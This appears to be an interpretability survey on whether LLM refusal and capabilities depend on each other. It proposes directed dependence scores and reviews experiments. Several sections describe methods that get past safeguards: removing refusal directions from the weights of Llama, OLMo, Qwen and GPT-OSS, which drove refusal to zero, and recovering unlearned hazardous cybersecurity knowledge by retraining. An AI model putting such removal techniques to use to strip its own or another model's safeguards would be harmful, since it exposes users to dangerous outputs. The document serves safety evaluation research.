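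Brief retraining tests whether erased knowledge remains in the weights. Li and colleagues retrained unlearned models on a random fifth of the erased material. For Llama-3-8B after gradient ascent, accuracy on questions about dangerous cybersecurity knowledge rose from 35.4% to 59.6%. Any model can learn facts from a text that states them, so the return of facts that the retraining did not cover is stronger evidence that knowledge remained. *Erase or Hide?* describes this kind of recovery, and *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports it even after training on unrelated material. A model trained on data that excluded the material is a good comparison, because it shows how fast a model learns the material when it has nothing to recover.

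A matched random control tests whether the damage is specific to the thing removed, but the control can itself harm the model. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating random attention heads from the same layers of GPT-Neo destroyed 97.1% of the behaviour under study, so ablating the intended heads could hardly do more damage.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes a control that overturned a result. Adding the harm direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B had seemed to flip 23% of its replies. He repeated the test with 20 random directions of the same length for comparison. This time the harm direction flipped no replies at either of two strengths, while the 95th percentile for the random directions was 61% of replies at one strength and 83% at the other. Most of the replies had been close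 to the borderline, so almost any large disturbance could flip them.

A control can also change the model's activations too little. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it may change the activation much less than removing a direction the model relies on. An experimenter can address this by also removing a meaningful but unrelated direction, or by matching the size of the change as well as the number of dimensions removed.

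### When refusal disappears into nonsense

The last check is whether the model still writes coherent text. Reblitz-Richardson shows why this matters using GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. He estimated three refusal directions, at different points in the prompt and the reasoning, and removed each in turn.

Removing the direction taken from the end of the prompt turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers. Removing the direction taken from the last token of the reasoning changed none. Removing the third direction, an average over the whole reasoning, eliminated refusal in 88% of cases, but only because the output became incoherent.

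The third removal damaged the model's ability to write anything at all. An experimenter who counted only refusals would have recorded it as a success. The model would then have done badly on a later test of chemistry or arithmetic, and the experimenter might have concluded that these capabilities depend on refusal. The three results do show that no single direction among those tested controls refusal in this model.

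### Two removals of one direction

A model's text can also stay coherent when the removal has failed. In OLMo 3, Reblitz-Richardson projected the refusal direction out of the activations at one layer and compared the model's decisions on 100 harmful requests. 33 decisions changed from compliance to refusal and 17 from refusal to compliance, so the refusal rate rose from 62% to 78% instead of falling.

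Removing any of five random directions changed no decisions, and removing a direction associated with the assistant's voice changed one. But removing the direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements changed 12, all from compliance to refusal, so the effect was not unique to the refusal direction. The changed answers were coherent, including all 33 new refusals, but the 17 new compliances opened with "Certainly, however" and then redirected the user, so it is doubtful whether they gave real help.

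When Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction from the model's weights instead, refusal fell from 57.5% to zero on the same requests. The two experiments also used different layers and test setups, which is why their baselines differ, so the method may not fully explain the difference in results. He treats the two methods as different instruments and bases his claims about removing refusal only on the weight-level result.

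The seaside example suggests one reason why a projection might change decisions in both directions. If accepted requests have negative scores along the refusal direction and refused ones have positive scores, setting every score to zero pushes accepted requests towards refusal and refused ones towards compliance. Later layers could also restore part of the signal. Both explanations are guesses. Either way, a capability test on the projected model would not measure what the model can do without refusal, because the model was refusing more than before.

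### When other parts make up for the loss

After an ablation, the remaining parts of a network often seem to compensate for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair. Self-repair can make a dependence look smaller than it is, because the behaviour partly survives the loss of a component the model was using.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one at a time, from Pythia-410M, a small language model. As it removed more of them, backup heads contributed more, and heads that had been suppressing copied words almost stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connection from the ten heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, which suggests that indirect routes through the network also matter.

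Ahmad and colleagues doubt that the network is reacting to damage at all. They studied how four models judge statements to be true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried slightly more than half of the verdict, and many later units pushed against them even in the intact model. When the experimenters weakened the main signal, the opposition weakened in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues call these opposing units counterweights and describe their contribution to the verdict by a straight line:

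$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\text{own}$ is the part that doesn't depend on the main signal and $\gamma$ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 units that the main signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights.

In an invented example, the main signal contributes $10\lambda$ to a verdict and a counterweight contributes $1 - 3\lambda$. The intact model has $\lambda = 1$, so the total is $10 - 2 = 8$. An ablation that sets $\lambda$ to 0 leaves a total of 1. The measured drop is 7, although the main signal was contributing 10. The difference of 3 looks like repair, even though the counterweight followed the same rule throughout.

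The right number depends on what "need" means. The net drop of 7 suits a developer who wants to know whether refusal will survive the deletion of some knowledge, because the components that compensate for the loss will also do so in the real deletion. But it underestimates how much the current model uses that knowledge.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by removing the main components first, then ranking the others by how much more their removal matters than it did in the intact model. Measuring single components in the intact model can miss backups, because a dormant backup may look the same as an irrelevant component. Such a test might find the cruder cue that keeps a model refusing after it loses its harm direction. But these studies of compensation used narrow tasks, such as true-or-false verdicts and name completion, so it is still unclear how much compensation occurs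 in refusal.

### Why the two removals are rarely equal

Comparing the two directions of dependence requires removing refusal in one experiment and a capability in the other. Refusal is often easier to remove because it is a single decision, made just before the model starts to answer, and pairs of harmful and harmless requests isolate it fairly well.

Refusal in OLMo 3 comes from many parts of the network. Reblitz-Richardson needed 67 attention heads to account for 80% of the refusal-specific signal that the heads write. But the heads write it into a narrow channel at the last token before the answer, where the activations vary in only about 15 effective dimensions. Other models may have no such channel to target, as GPT-OSS shows.

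Hazardous knowledge consists of many facts, each of which a model can retrieve in several ways. What it knows about cash deposits overlaps with what it knows about banks, taxes and fraud trials. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* proposes that features shared across topics may explain why training on unrelated material can bring erased knowledge back. It also considers the simpler explanation that the erasure was so slight that any small change to the weights could undo it. If the features are shared, removing all the hazardous knowledge is likely to damage ordinary knowledge too, and avoiding that damage is likely to leave some of the hazardous knowledge behind.

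A comparison can involve removing nearly all of a model's refusal but only part of its knowledge. If the knowledge survives the removal of refusal, that is good evidence that it doesn't need refusal. But if unlearning erased only a third of the knowledge and the model still refuses, this shows only that refusal can work without that third.

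## Scores that tell the two directions apart

Experimenters measure the effects of removing refusal and removing a capability in different units, perhaps as a fall in test accuracy for the first and a fall in refusal rate for the second. A directed score puts both effects on one scale and keeps them separate. Papers on refusal often report simpler measures, such as an angle or a correlation, which cannot show which of the two depends on the other.

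### Measures that come out the same both ways

The cosine between two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so swapping the directions changes nothing. Subspace overlap extends the idea to planes and larger spans. Sharma and colleagues compute it as

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert B_1^{\top} B_2 \rVert_F^2$$

where the columns of $B_1$ and $B_2$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the two subspaces, $k$ is the smaller of the two dimensions, and the double bars stand for the sum of the squared entries. The result is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Swapping the subspaces only turns the matrix on its side, which leaves the sum of squares as it was.

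Correlation divides the covariance of two variables by the product of their standard deviations, so it is symmetric too. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(B;C) = H(B) + H(C) - H(B,C)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $H(B,C)$ is the entropy of the pair. A mutual information of 0.3 bits between refusal and harm recognition can occur whether refusal requires recognition, recognition requires refusal, both or neither.

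The geometry of directions can also be a poor predictor of their effects. The eleven refusal directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* fell into two clusters in Gemma-2-9B-IT, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that are underspecified or beyond the model's abilities. But steering the model along any of them had broadly similar effects on how often it refused.

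### A directed score that is not causal

Dividing mutual information by the entropy of one variable gives it a direction. *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (2013) describes both possible divisions:

$$U(B\mid C) = \frac{I(B;C)}{H(B)}, \qquad U(C\mid B) = \frac{I(B;C)}{H(C)}$$

$U(B\mid C)$ is the uncertainty coefficient, the share of the uncertainty about $B$ that disappears once $C$ is known.

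Suppose a model refuses half of the harmful requests it recognises as harmful and none of the others. An experimenter gives it 100 harmful requests, many of them disguised, and records for each whether the model recognises the harm ($C$) and whether it refuses ($B$):

| | Refuses | Complies |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the harm | 25 | 25 |
| Does not recognise it | 0 | 50 |

Recognition splits evenly, so $H(C) = 1$ bit. A quarter of the requests end in refusal, so $H(B) = 0.811$ bits. The joint entropy is 1.5 bits, so the mutual information is $0.811 + 1 - 1.5 = 0.311$ bits. The uncertainty coefficients are $U(B\mid C) = 0.311/0.811 = 0.384$ and $U(C\mid B) = 0.311$. Recognition therefore predicts refusal better than refusal predicts recognition, which seems right for this model.

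Now the experimenter uses plainer requests, and the model recognises 90 of the 100:

| | Refuses | Complies |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the harm | 45 | 45 |
| Does not recognise it | 0 | 10 |

This time $H(C) = 0.469$, $H(B) = 0.993$ and the mutual information is 0.093 bits. $U(B\mid C)$ is 0.093 and $U(C\mid B)$ is 0.198, so the order has reversed even though the model is the same. With either set of requests, deleting the model's recognition would end every refusal, but its refusal could be deleted without affecting recognition.

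The reversal happens because the two coefficients share a numerator. The larger one always belongs to the variable with less entropy, meaning the one that splits less evenly, and the choice of test requests determines that. *Asymmetric predictability in causal discovery* (2022) proposes a "directed mutual information" that also takes into account which variable leaves less uncertainty about the other. But the definition of conditional entropy implies

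$$H(B\mid C) - H(C\mid B) = H(B) - H(C)$$

so this comparison, too, comes down to how evenly each variable splits. It may identify the better predictor, but a better predictor need not be a cause.

Two variables can also share information when neither depends on the other. If a model refuses any request containing the word "embezzle", and separately labels any such request harmful, the two outputs will agree almost perfectly, but removing either would not change the other.

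*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) uses small causal diagrams to argue that mutual information is not in general a suitable measure of causal strength. It argues the same about transfer entropy, a directed measure of how much one time series' past helps predict a second series beyond what the second's own past predicts. If two series copy each other's previous value at every step, each repeats every two steps, so its own past predicts it perfectly. Transfer entropy is then zero in both directions, even though each series gets every value from the other.

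The name "uncertainty coefficient" can also refer to a symmetric version of the score. *Proper Correlation Coefficients for Nominal Random Variables* (2025) uses it for $2I(B;C)/(H(B)+H(C))$, which is 0.344 for the first table whichever variable comes first.

### Normalised drops

A score of dependence therefore has to come from an intervention. The one below compares each readout before and after a removal. Its notation is introduced here and does not come from the literature:

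$$D(B\mid C) = \frac{b_0 - b_{-C}}{b_0 - b_{\min}}, \qquad D(C\mid B) = \frac{c_0 - c_{-B}}{c_0 - c_{\min}}$$

$B$ is the safety behaviour and $C$ is the capability. In the intact model their readouts are $b_0$ and $c_0$. Removing the capability changes the behaviour's readout to $b_{-C}$, and removing the behaviour changes the capability's readout to $c_{-B}$. The floors $b_{\min}$ and $c_{\min}$ are the readouts of a model that has entirely lost the behaviour or the capability, respectively. $D(B\mid C)$ measures how much the behaviour depends on the capability, and $D(C\mid B)$ measures how much the capability depends on the behaviour. Each score is 0 when removing one leaves the other's readout unchanged and 1 when it lowers that readout to its floor.

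Any large disturbance can lower a readout, so the experimenter subtracts the normalised drop from a matched random control and then takes the difference:

$$\tilde D = D - D_{\text{random}}, \qquad A = \tilde D(B\mid C) - \tilde D(C\mid B)$$

A positive $A$ means that the behaviour needs the capability more than the capability needs the behaviour.

In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and classifies requests as harmful or harmless with 90% accuracy. Guessing would classify half of the requests correctly, so the floor for classification accuracy is 50%.

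| Readout | What was removed | Floor | Intact | After removal | After random control | $D$ | $D_{\text{random}}$ | $\tilde D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Harm recognition | 0 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.855 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Sorting accuracy | Refusal | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The difference is $A = 0.65$. The floor matters a good deal in the lower row, where the fall from 0.90 to 0.84 is only 7% of the total accuracy but 15% of the accuracy above the floor.

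A narrow range also magnifies noise. With 200 separate test items in each condition, the standard error is about 0.04 for $\tilde D(B\mid C)$ and about 0.09 for $\tilde D(C\mid B)$, because the experimenter divides by 0.40 instead of 0.90 to get the second score. The $\tilde D(C\mid B)$ score of 0.10 is therefore indistinguishable from zero. Using the same items before and after the removal would usually reduce these errors. The difference between the two scores contains the noise of both. Because of this kind of noise, Reblitz-Richardson could not rely on a single comparison of two transfer ratios, 0.34 for refusal and 0.52 for moral judgement. The confidence interval for their difference included zero.

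Studies should report the control effect as well as subtract it. When intervening on random attention heads destroyed 97.1% of a behaviour in GPT-Neo, the corrected score could not have exceeded 0.029, whatever the effect of intervening on the intended heads. A low $\tilde D$ in such a case means that the experiment could not detect a dependence.

A plain refusal rate can be the wrong measure of $B$. Suppose that removing harm recognition makes the model refuse everything. The refusal rate rises from 0.90 to 1, so $D(B\mid C)$ is $-0.11$, as if the behaviour had improved. An experimenter could instead use the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. If that gap was 0.85 in the intact model, it falls to zero and $D(B\mid C)$ is 1, meaning that the model has completely lost the ability to refuse selectively.

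### Why the difference is not enough

The difference between the two drops is zero for a model with drops of 0.9 and 0.9, and also for a model with drops of 0.05 and 0.05. In the first model, removing either refusal or capability removes most of the other. In the second, the two are almost independent, and anyone who removed the refusal would keep 95% of the capability.

| Arrangement | $\tilde D(B\mid C)$ | $\tilde D(C\mid B)$ | $A$ |
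|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal works like a word filter | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Refusal needs recognition, as a bell needs its sensor | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Capability works only while refusal is intact | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.85 |
| Both use the same parts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Equal values of $A$ can mislead even when they are large. Drops of 0.95 and 0.45 give $A = 0.5$, and so do drops of 0.50 and 0, but removing refusal would lower capability by almost half in the first model and not at all in the second. A developer who wants to publish weights needs $\tilde D(C\mid B)$ for hazardous knowledge, while one who plans to delete that knowledge needs $\tilde D(B\mid C)$. Neither value can be calculated from $A$ alone.

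In the gate model from earlier, the drops are 1 and 0 when the gate is separate. With six shared parts, the first drop is still 1 but the second is 0.6, because removing the whole gate lowers performance on the other tasks by 0.30 out of a possible 0.50. The dependence is still stronger in one direction, but much of it is now mutual.

These scores describe a particular pair of removals. They can show a difference that the model does not have if a readout is at its ceiling or the two removals are at different depths.

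### Removing and restoring are different tests

Both drops also have to come from the same kind of intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two ways of copying activations between a normal run and a run on an altered prompt. Copying from the altered run into the normal one tests whether the normal run's activations are necessary for the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether they are sufficient to restore it.

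Suppose a model refuses if it detects either an alarming word or a harmful intention. When both cues are present, removing one changes nothing, because the other still triggers the refusal. In a run with neither cue, restoring one brings the refusal back. If the model requires both cues, removing either one stops the refusal, and restoring only one does not bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other.

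*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically. In its simplified network, the effect of patching a component depends on $\beta\delta$, where $\beta$ is the component's weight in the output and $\delta$ is the difference between its activations in the two runs. The effect of ablating it depends on $\beta\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is its activation in the run under study. Neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions. For example, a component with an activation of 10 on both a harmful request and the matched harmless request has $\delta = 0$, so patching it does nothing, but ablating it might badly damage the model.

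An experimenter who measured one direction by restoring and the other by removing could therefore find an asymmetry that came entirely from the mismatch. The normalised drops use removal throughout, so they measure necessity and understate a component's contribution when backups compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of what a disrupted component had contributed, so removal would reveal only about 30%.

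### A directed matrix for kinds of refusal

Sharma and colleagues have published something close to a directed score, but it relates different kinds of refusal to each other, not refusal to capability. They generated 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful acts, copyright, sexual content, deception or malice, and breaches of platform policy. They presented each request twice, once with an instruction to be as helpful as possible and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. For each pair, they subtracted one last-token activation from the other. They then subtracted the average difference and kept the two directions along which the differences varied most. These directions define a plane in the space of activations, or rank-2 subspace, which represents the behaviour.

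Since both prompts contain the same request, the subspace captures how the model's response to the two instructions varies within a category, rather than what the model has learned about copyright or fraud.

Their readout is a decision margin, which compares the probabilities the model gives to two labels when it has to choose one:

$$M = \log P(\text{REFUSE}) - \log P(\text{COMPLY})$$

They projected out the subspace of one category and measured the change in the average margin on held-out requests from every category. The six models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, all in versions trained to follow instructions. For Gemma-2-9B, at the eighth layer from the output, the changes were:

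| Subspace removed | Against policy | Deceptive | Harmful | Sexual content | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against policy | −8.17 | −7.82 | −6.71 | −7.78 | −8.73 |
| Deceptive | −7.86 | −7.86 | −6.99 | −7.55 | −7.25 |
| Harmful | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.47 | −0.34 | −0.23 |
| Sexual content | +0.70 | +1.03 | +1.31 | +0.98 | +0.31 |
| Copyright | +3.44 | +3.12 | +2.85 | +3.19 | +3.84 |

Removing the "against policy" subspace lowered the margin on harmful requests by 6.71, which divides the odds of the refusal label by about 820. Removing the "harmful" subspace lowered the margin on policy requests by 0.21, which divides the odds by about 1.2. Removing the copyright subspace made refusal more likely in every category. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this subspace helps the model judge borderline cases and the model becomes more cautious without it.

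To summarise such a matrix, they compute a net influence for each category $c$, the total effect it sends minus the total it receives:

$$N(c) = \sum_{b \neq c} \lvert \Delta M_{c \to b} \rvert - \sum_{a \neq c} \lvert \Delta M_{a \to c} \rvert$$

For the matrix above, the scores are +18.8 for "against policy", +17.4 for deception, −3.9 for copyright, −15.5 for sexual content and −16.8 for harmful acts. As with $A$, a score near zero is ambiguous. Copyright's score is fairly near zero because it sends 12.6 and receives 16.5, but a category that sent and received nothing would have a similar score. Because the score uses absolute values, it also doesn't show whether a removal made refusal more or less likely.

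The rows of the matrix are nearly constant, so the effect depends greatly on which subspace was removed but is about the same whichever category was tested. Removing a given subspace seems to shift one general decision to refuse or comply by a roughly fixed amount. This is a simpler description than the one Sharma and colleagues give, in which some categories are upstream control points whose effects spread to the others. If it is right, the large difference between −6.71 and −0.21 means that one subspace moves this decision more than the other does. The difference isn't good evidence that refusing harmful requests needs whatever the model uses to refuse policy breaches.

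Averages over the last twelve layers of the three smaller models point the same way. Removing a category's subspace affected the other categories nearly as much as its own:

| Model | Mean effect on own category | Mean effect on other categories | Mean effect of a random subspace | Own effect divided by random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 | 319 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 | 198 |
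| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 | 147 |

The random baseline was 147 to 319 times smaller, although an appendix gives the range as 24 to 319, and the ratio fell as low as 11 for single layers of Mistral. Sharma and colleagues ran this control only on the three smaller models. It shows that removing an arbitrary plane does not have these effects. But the control is weak because removing a random plane changes an activation very little, and it cannot show that a subspace is specific to its category. Specificity also depends on how many directions are removed. In Gemma-2-9B, removing one direction per category affected the removed category 1.75 times as much as the others. The ratio fell to 1.13 with two directions and 0.82 with three.

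### Overlap does not predict the effect

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether overlap between two subspaces predicts how strongly ablating one affects the other. Before measuring overlap, they removed the two components that correlated best with the decision margin, because all the categories share the decision to refuse or comply, and this alone could make their subspaces look alike. Average overlap then fell from 0.833 to 0.667 in Llama-3-8B but rose slightly in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The ablations used the subspaces from before this step, so the overlaps describe somewhat different subspaces from the ones ablated.

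Overlap only weakly predicted the size of the effect. The correlation was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.21 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B, so overlap accounted for at most 18% of the variation in these models. Among the larger models, the correlation was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small showed a different pattern. No symmetric measure could have predicted direction much better. The deception and sexual-content subspaces of Gemma-2-9B overlap by 0.69 in either order, but removing the deception subspace lowered the margin on sexual content by 7.55, while removing the sexual-content subspace raised the margin on deception by 1.03.

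The proposed explanation for the asymmetry is that some subspaces lie closer to the model's decision subspace, the directions that track the choice between refusing and complying. The evidence for this is mixed. In Mistral-7B, the deception subspace was the closest to the decision subspace, at 34.9 degrees, but removing it changed the margins by only 0.3 to 0.6. Removing the sexual-content subspace, which was further away at 56.4 degrees, changed them by 16 to 18. For the larger models, an appendix reports that greater angles went with stronger effects in several cases, which is the opposite of the main claim.

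A category's place in the directed matrix also depends on the requests used, so it is not a fixed property of the model. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on eight categories from existing collections of harmful prompts. In the same layer of Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for sexual content lowered every margin by 3.7 to 4.2, whereas it had raised them with the generated requests.

### What it would take to include a capability

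The paper also studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's statements even when they are false. It divides sycophancy by topic into geography, history, mathematics, science and matters of opinion, and tests these topics only against each other. No experiment removes refusal and then measures sycophancy, and none measures a capability, so the asymmetries are all within a single behaviour.

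To extend the method, an experimenter would have to measure the capability separately, for example by accuracy on chemistry questions or on sorting harmful requests from harmless ones. All five refusal categories share the REFUSE and COMPLY labels, which may be why the rows of the matrix are so uniform. A change of 3 in a log-probability margin can't be compared with a loss of 3 points on a chemistry test. The margin also has no natural floor, so the experimenter would need a refusal rate or a similar bounded measure to calculate a normalised drop. Written answers would be better than forced labels, because a margin can fall by several units without the model's decision changing.

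The removal method would also have to change, because hazardous knowledge is unlikely to fit in a two-dimensional plane at one layer, though a signal like harm recognition might. The experimenter would need to remove the knowledge by other means, confirm that it was gone, and add a control that removes something meaningful but unrelated. With those changes, a single pair of entries in the matrix would give $D(B\mid C)$ and $D(C\mid B)$.

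### Representational independence

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, define independence between two directions by intervention instead of by the angle between them. They began with a pair of perpendicular refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B. Projecting out one of two perpendicular directions can't change an activation's component along the other at that layer. But it changes the input to later layers, which may then write more or less along the other direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

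They call directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ representationally independent if, at every layer $l$ in the chosen set,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu)$$

where $x^{(l)}$ is the normal activation and $x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation when $\mu$ is removed throughout the run. In words, removing $\mu$ must not change how strongly the model expresses $\lambda$, and removing $\lambda$ must not change how strongly it expresses $\mu$.

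The definition consists of two one-way conditions, each an equation that an experimenter can check separately. If only the condition on $\lambda$ fails, $\lambda$ depends on $\mu$ but $\mu$ does not depend on $\lambda$. Wollschläger and colleagues plot the two effects separately, but they use the definition to search for pairs that satisfy both conditions. Their training objective adds the squared violations of the two equations, and the sum cannot distinguish a one-way dependence from a milder mutual one. Keeping the two terms separate would give a directed score.

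Such a score would only describe representations, and most safety claims need more than that. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing each of the independent directions still affected refusal, so two directions can have no effect on each other and still both contribute to the same behaviour.

The cosine also depends on the length of the whole activation, so removing $\mu$ can raise the cosine with $\lambda$ without changing the component along $\lambda$. For example, if $\lambda = (1, 0)$ and $\mu = (0, 1)$, the activation $(3, 4)$ has a cosine of $3/5 = 0.6$ with $\lambda$. Removing $\mu$ leaves $(3, 0)$, which has a cosine of 1. In a real model, a single direction usually accounts for much less of the activation. If $\mu$ accounts for 10% of the squared length, removing it raises the cosine by about 5%. An experimenter who wants a one-way score could avoid this distortion by measuring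 the component along $\lambda$ instead.

### Adding and removing the same thing

Another asymmetry is easy to confuse with one-way dependence. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared switching a refusal off with switching it on. They gave Qwen2.5-7B harmless questions with two possible answers and told it either to answer or to withhold the answer. They then copied activations between the two runs.

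Copying the final token's activation from the answering run into the withholding run restored the correct answer every time, across layers 16 to 26. Copying in the reverse direction did not suppress the answer beyond the baseline. To produce explicit refusals, Liu and colleagues had to copy activations at the last three tokens, which raised the refusal rate from 0% to 84%. When the instruction was to give the wrong answer instead of withholding the right one, copying at a single token worked in both directions, so the imbalance is not a general feature of overriding an instruction.

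Adding the average difference between the two runs to the activations of the answering run produced the same imbalance. At layer 16, a strength of 0.5 stopped all the answers, but explicit refusals reached 84% only at a strength of 2. The model can evidently stop answering without producing a coherent refusal.

This compares two operations on one behaviour, whereas $D(B\mid C)$ and $D(C\mid B)$ compare the removal of two different things. A refusal could be easy to switch off and hard to switch on in any of the four arrangements above, including the one where removing it would destroy the capability. Liu and colleagues do report one result about knowledge. A linear probe could read the withheld answer perfectly while the model was refusing to give it, so withholding an answer does not erase it. This does not show whether the answer would remain in the model if the refusal were removed, because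 a model that refuses on instruction has had nothing removed.

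## Testing whether the capability needs the refusal

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that removing a single direction from the chat models of the time disabled refusal and impaired little else. If this held generally, every capability would be almost independent of safety behaviour. Later experiments mostly support this for harm recognition, but some models get worse at moral judgement and long reasoning.

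### Moral judgement in three models

The most direct comparison is in a single-author preprint by Reblitz-Richardson. He removed one refusal direction from the weights of each of three chat models and ran the same tests before and after. One test counted refusals of held-out harmful requests. Another asked for forced-choice moral judgements on 48 scenarios, meaning the model had to pick one of the answers offered.

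| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Judgement accuracy before | Judgement accuracy after | Correct scenarios out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.575 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 36 → 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.812 | 42 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.900 | 0.475 | 0.75 | 0.604 | 36 → 29 |

The last column converts the accuracies back into whole scenarios. In OLMo and Qwen, refusal vanished and judgement moved by two or three scenarios, which is within the range that random directions produced. In the earlier OLMo experiment, which used other harmful requests, judgement fell by one scenario (from 0.75 to 0.73). Changes of minus one in one run and plus two in another suggest roughly how noisy the results are.

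Llama differs on both tests. The removal ended only about half of its refusals of harmful requests, and Llama lost seven of its 36 correct judgements. Random directions of the same size left its accuracy at about 0.747, and doubling their size left it at 0.74. Removing a direction associated with the assistant's voice also left accuracy at 0.75, so removing just any meaningful direction doesn't cause the loss. The removal was still effective on a separate set of borderline requests, where it raised Llama's compliance from 0.70 to 0.95.

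Calculating normalised drops from these losses requires the accuracy that guessing would give. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't state how many answers each scenario offers. There are probably two, giving a chance level of 0.5, because he builds a related direction by contrasting approving with disapproving judgements. Since this is an assumption, the table below also shows the drops for four options.

| Model | Share of refusals removed | Normalised drop in judgement, two options | Normalised drop in judgement, four options |
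|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 100% | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.58 | 0.29 |

For Llama, the random control accounts for only 0.01 of the drop, so the corrected score $\tilde D(C\mid B)$ with two options is 0.57. The 95% interval for the loss is wide, from 0.06 to 0.25 in raw accuracy, or a normalised drop of 0.24 to 1. Llama therefore lost somewhere between about a quarter and all of its above-chance moral judgement when the direction was removed.

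Llama's score also comes from a model that still refuses nearly half of the harmful requests, whereas $D(C\mid B)$ is supposed to measure what happens when the behaviour is gone. Removing the remaining refusals in the same way might impair the model's judgement further, while a different removal method might impair it less.

### Judgement fell before refusal did

Reblitz-Richardson also removed the direction from Llama at half strength. The model still refused 90% of the harmful requests, as before, but its judgement accuracy fell by 0.083, or four scenarios (95% interval 0.02 to 0.17). At full strength, it fell by 0.146.

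This is hard to reconcile with the most literal reading of the result, that Llama judges worse because it no longer refuses, since at half strength it still refused as often as before. The direction probably carries something that moral judgement also uses, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to Llama's refusal drawing on broad moral content. In the gate model, the two functions would share parts, so damage to a shared part would affect both without either loss causing the other.

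The removal can also weaken refusal without changing the refusal rate. If the model is strongly inclined to refuse a request, that inclination can weaken considerably before any answer changes. The moral scenarios may have been closer calls, so a smaller disturbance could flip some of them. Measuring the decision margin at each strength would show whether refusal was unaffected at half strength or had weakened but stayed above the threshold.

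Reblitz-Richardson trained new probes to detect moral content after the removal, and they scored 1.0 in all three models, the same as before. This is consistent with OLMo's steady judgements. Llama's judgements got worse even though its activations still contained the information. Recognising that a text has moral content is also easier than deciding whether an act is wrong. An experimenter who relied on the probes alone would have reported no dependence in Llama.

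### Harm recognition at two token positions

A monitor needs the model to keep recognising harm even when it stops refusing. Zhao and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on whether this happens, using chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. The chat format for each model adds a few fixed markers between the user's request and the model's answer. All three models refused harmful requests less often without those markers. Llama-3's refusal rate, for instance, fell from 96% to 58.9%.

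This suggested that the models form the refusal only while processing the markers, so Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at two positions, the last token of the request and the last marker. At each position they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model had refused, and of harmless requests that it had accepted. The two averages, $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$, serve as reference points for any other activation $h$ at the same layer:

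$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

The score is positive when $h$ points more towards the refused harmful requests. It can't separate harm from refusal on requests that the model handled correctly, because the model refused exactly the harmful ones. The informative cases are the harmful requests that the model accepted and the harmless ones that it refused.

At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted mostly still scored as harmful, and harmless requests that it refused mostly scored as harmless. At the last marker, the activations instead grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. This refusal pattern appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama-2.

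### The reply-inversion test

Because grouping activations shows only a correlation, Zhao and colleagues also intervened. Adding either direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse it, so refusals alone cannot show that the directions differ. The reply-inversion test avoids this problem with a prompt that describes what a user wants, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm should then lead the model to answer "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse should still favour "No".

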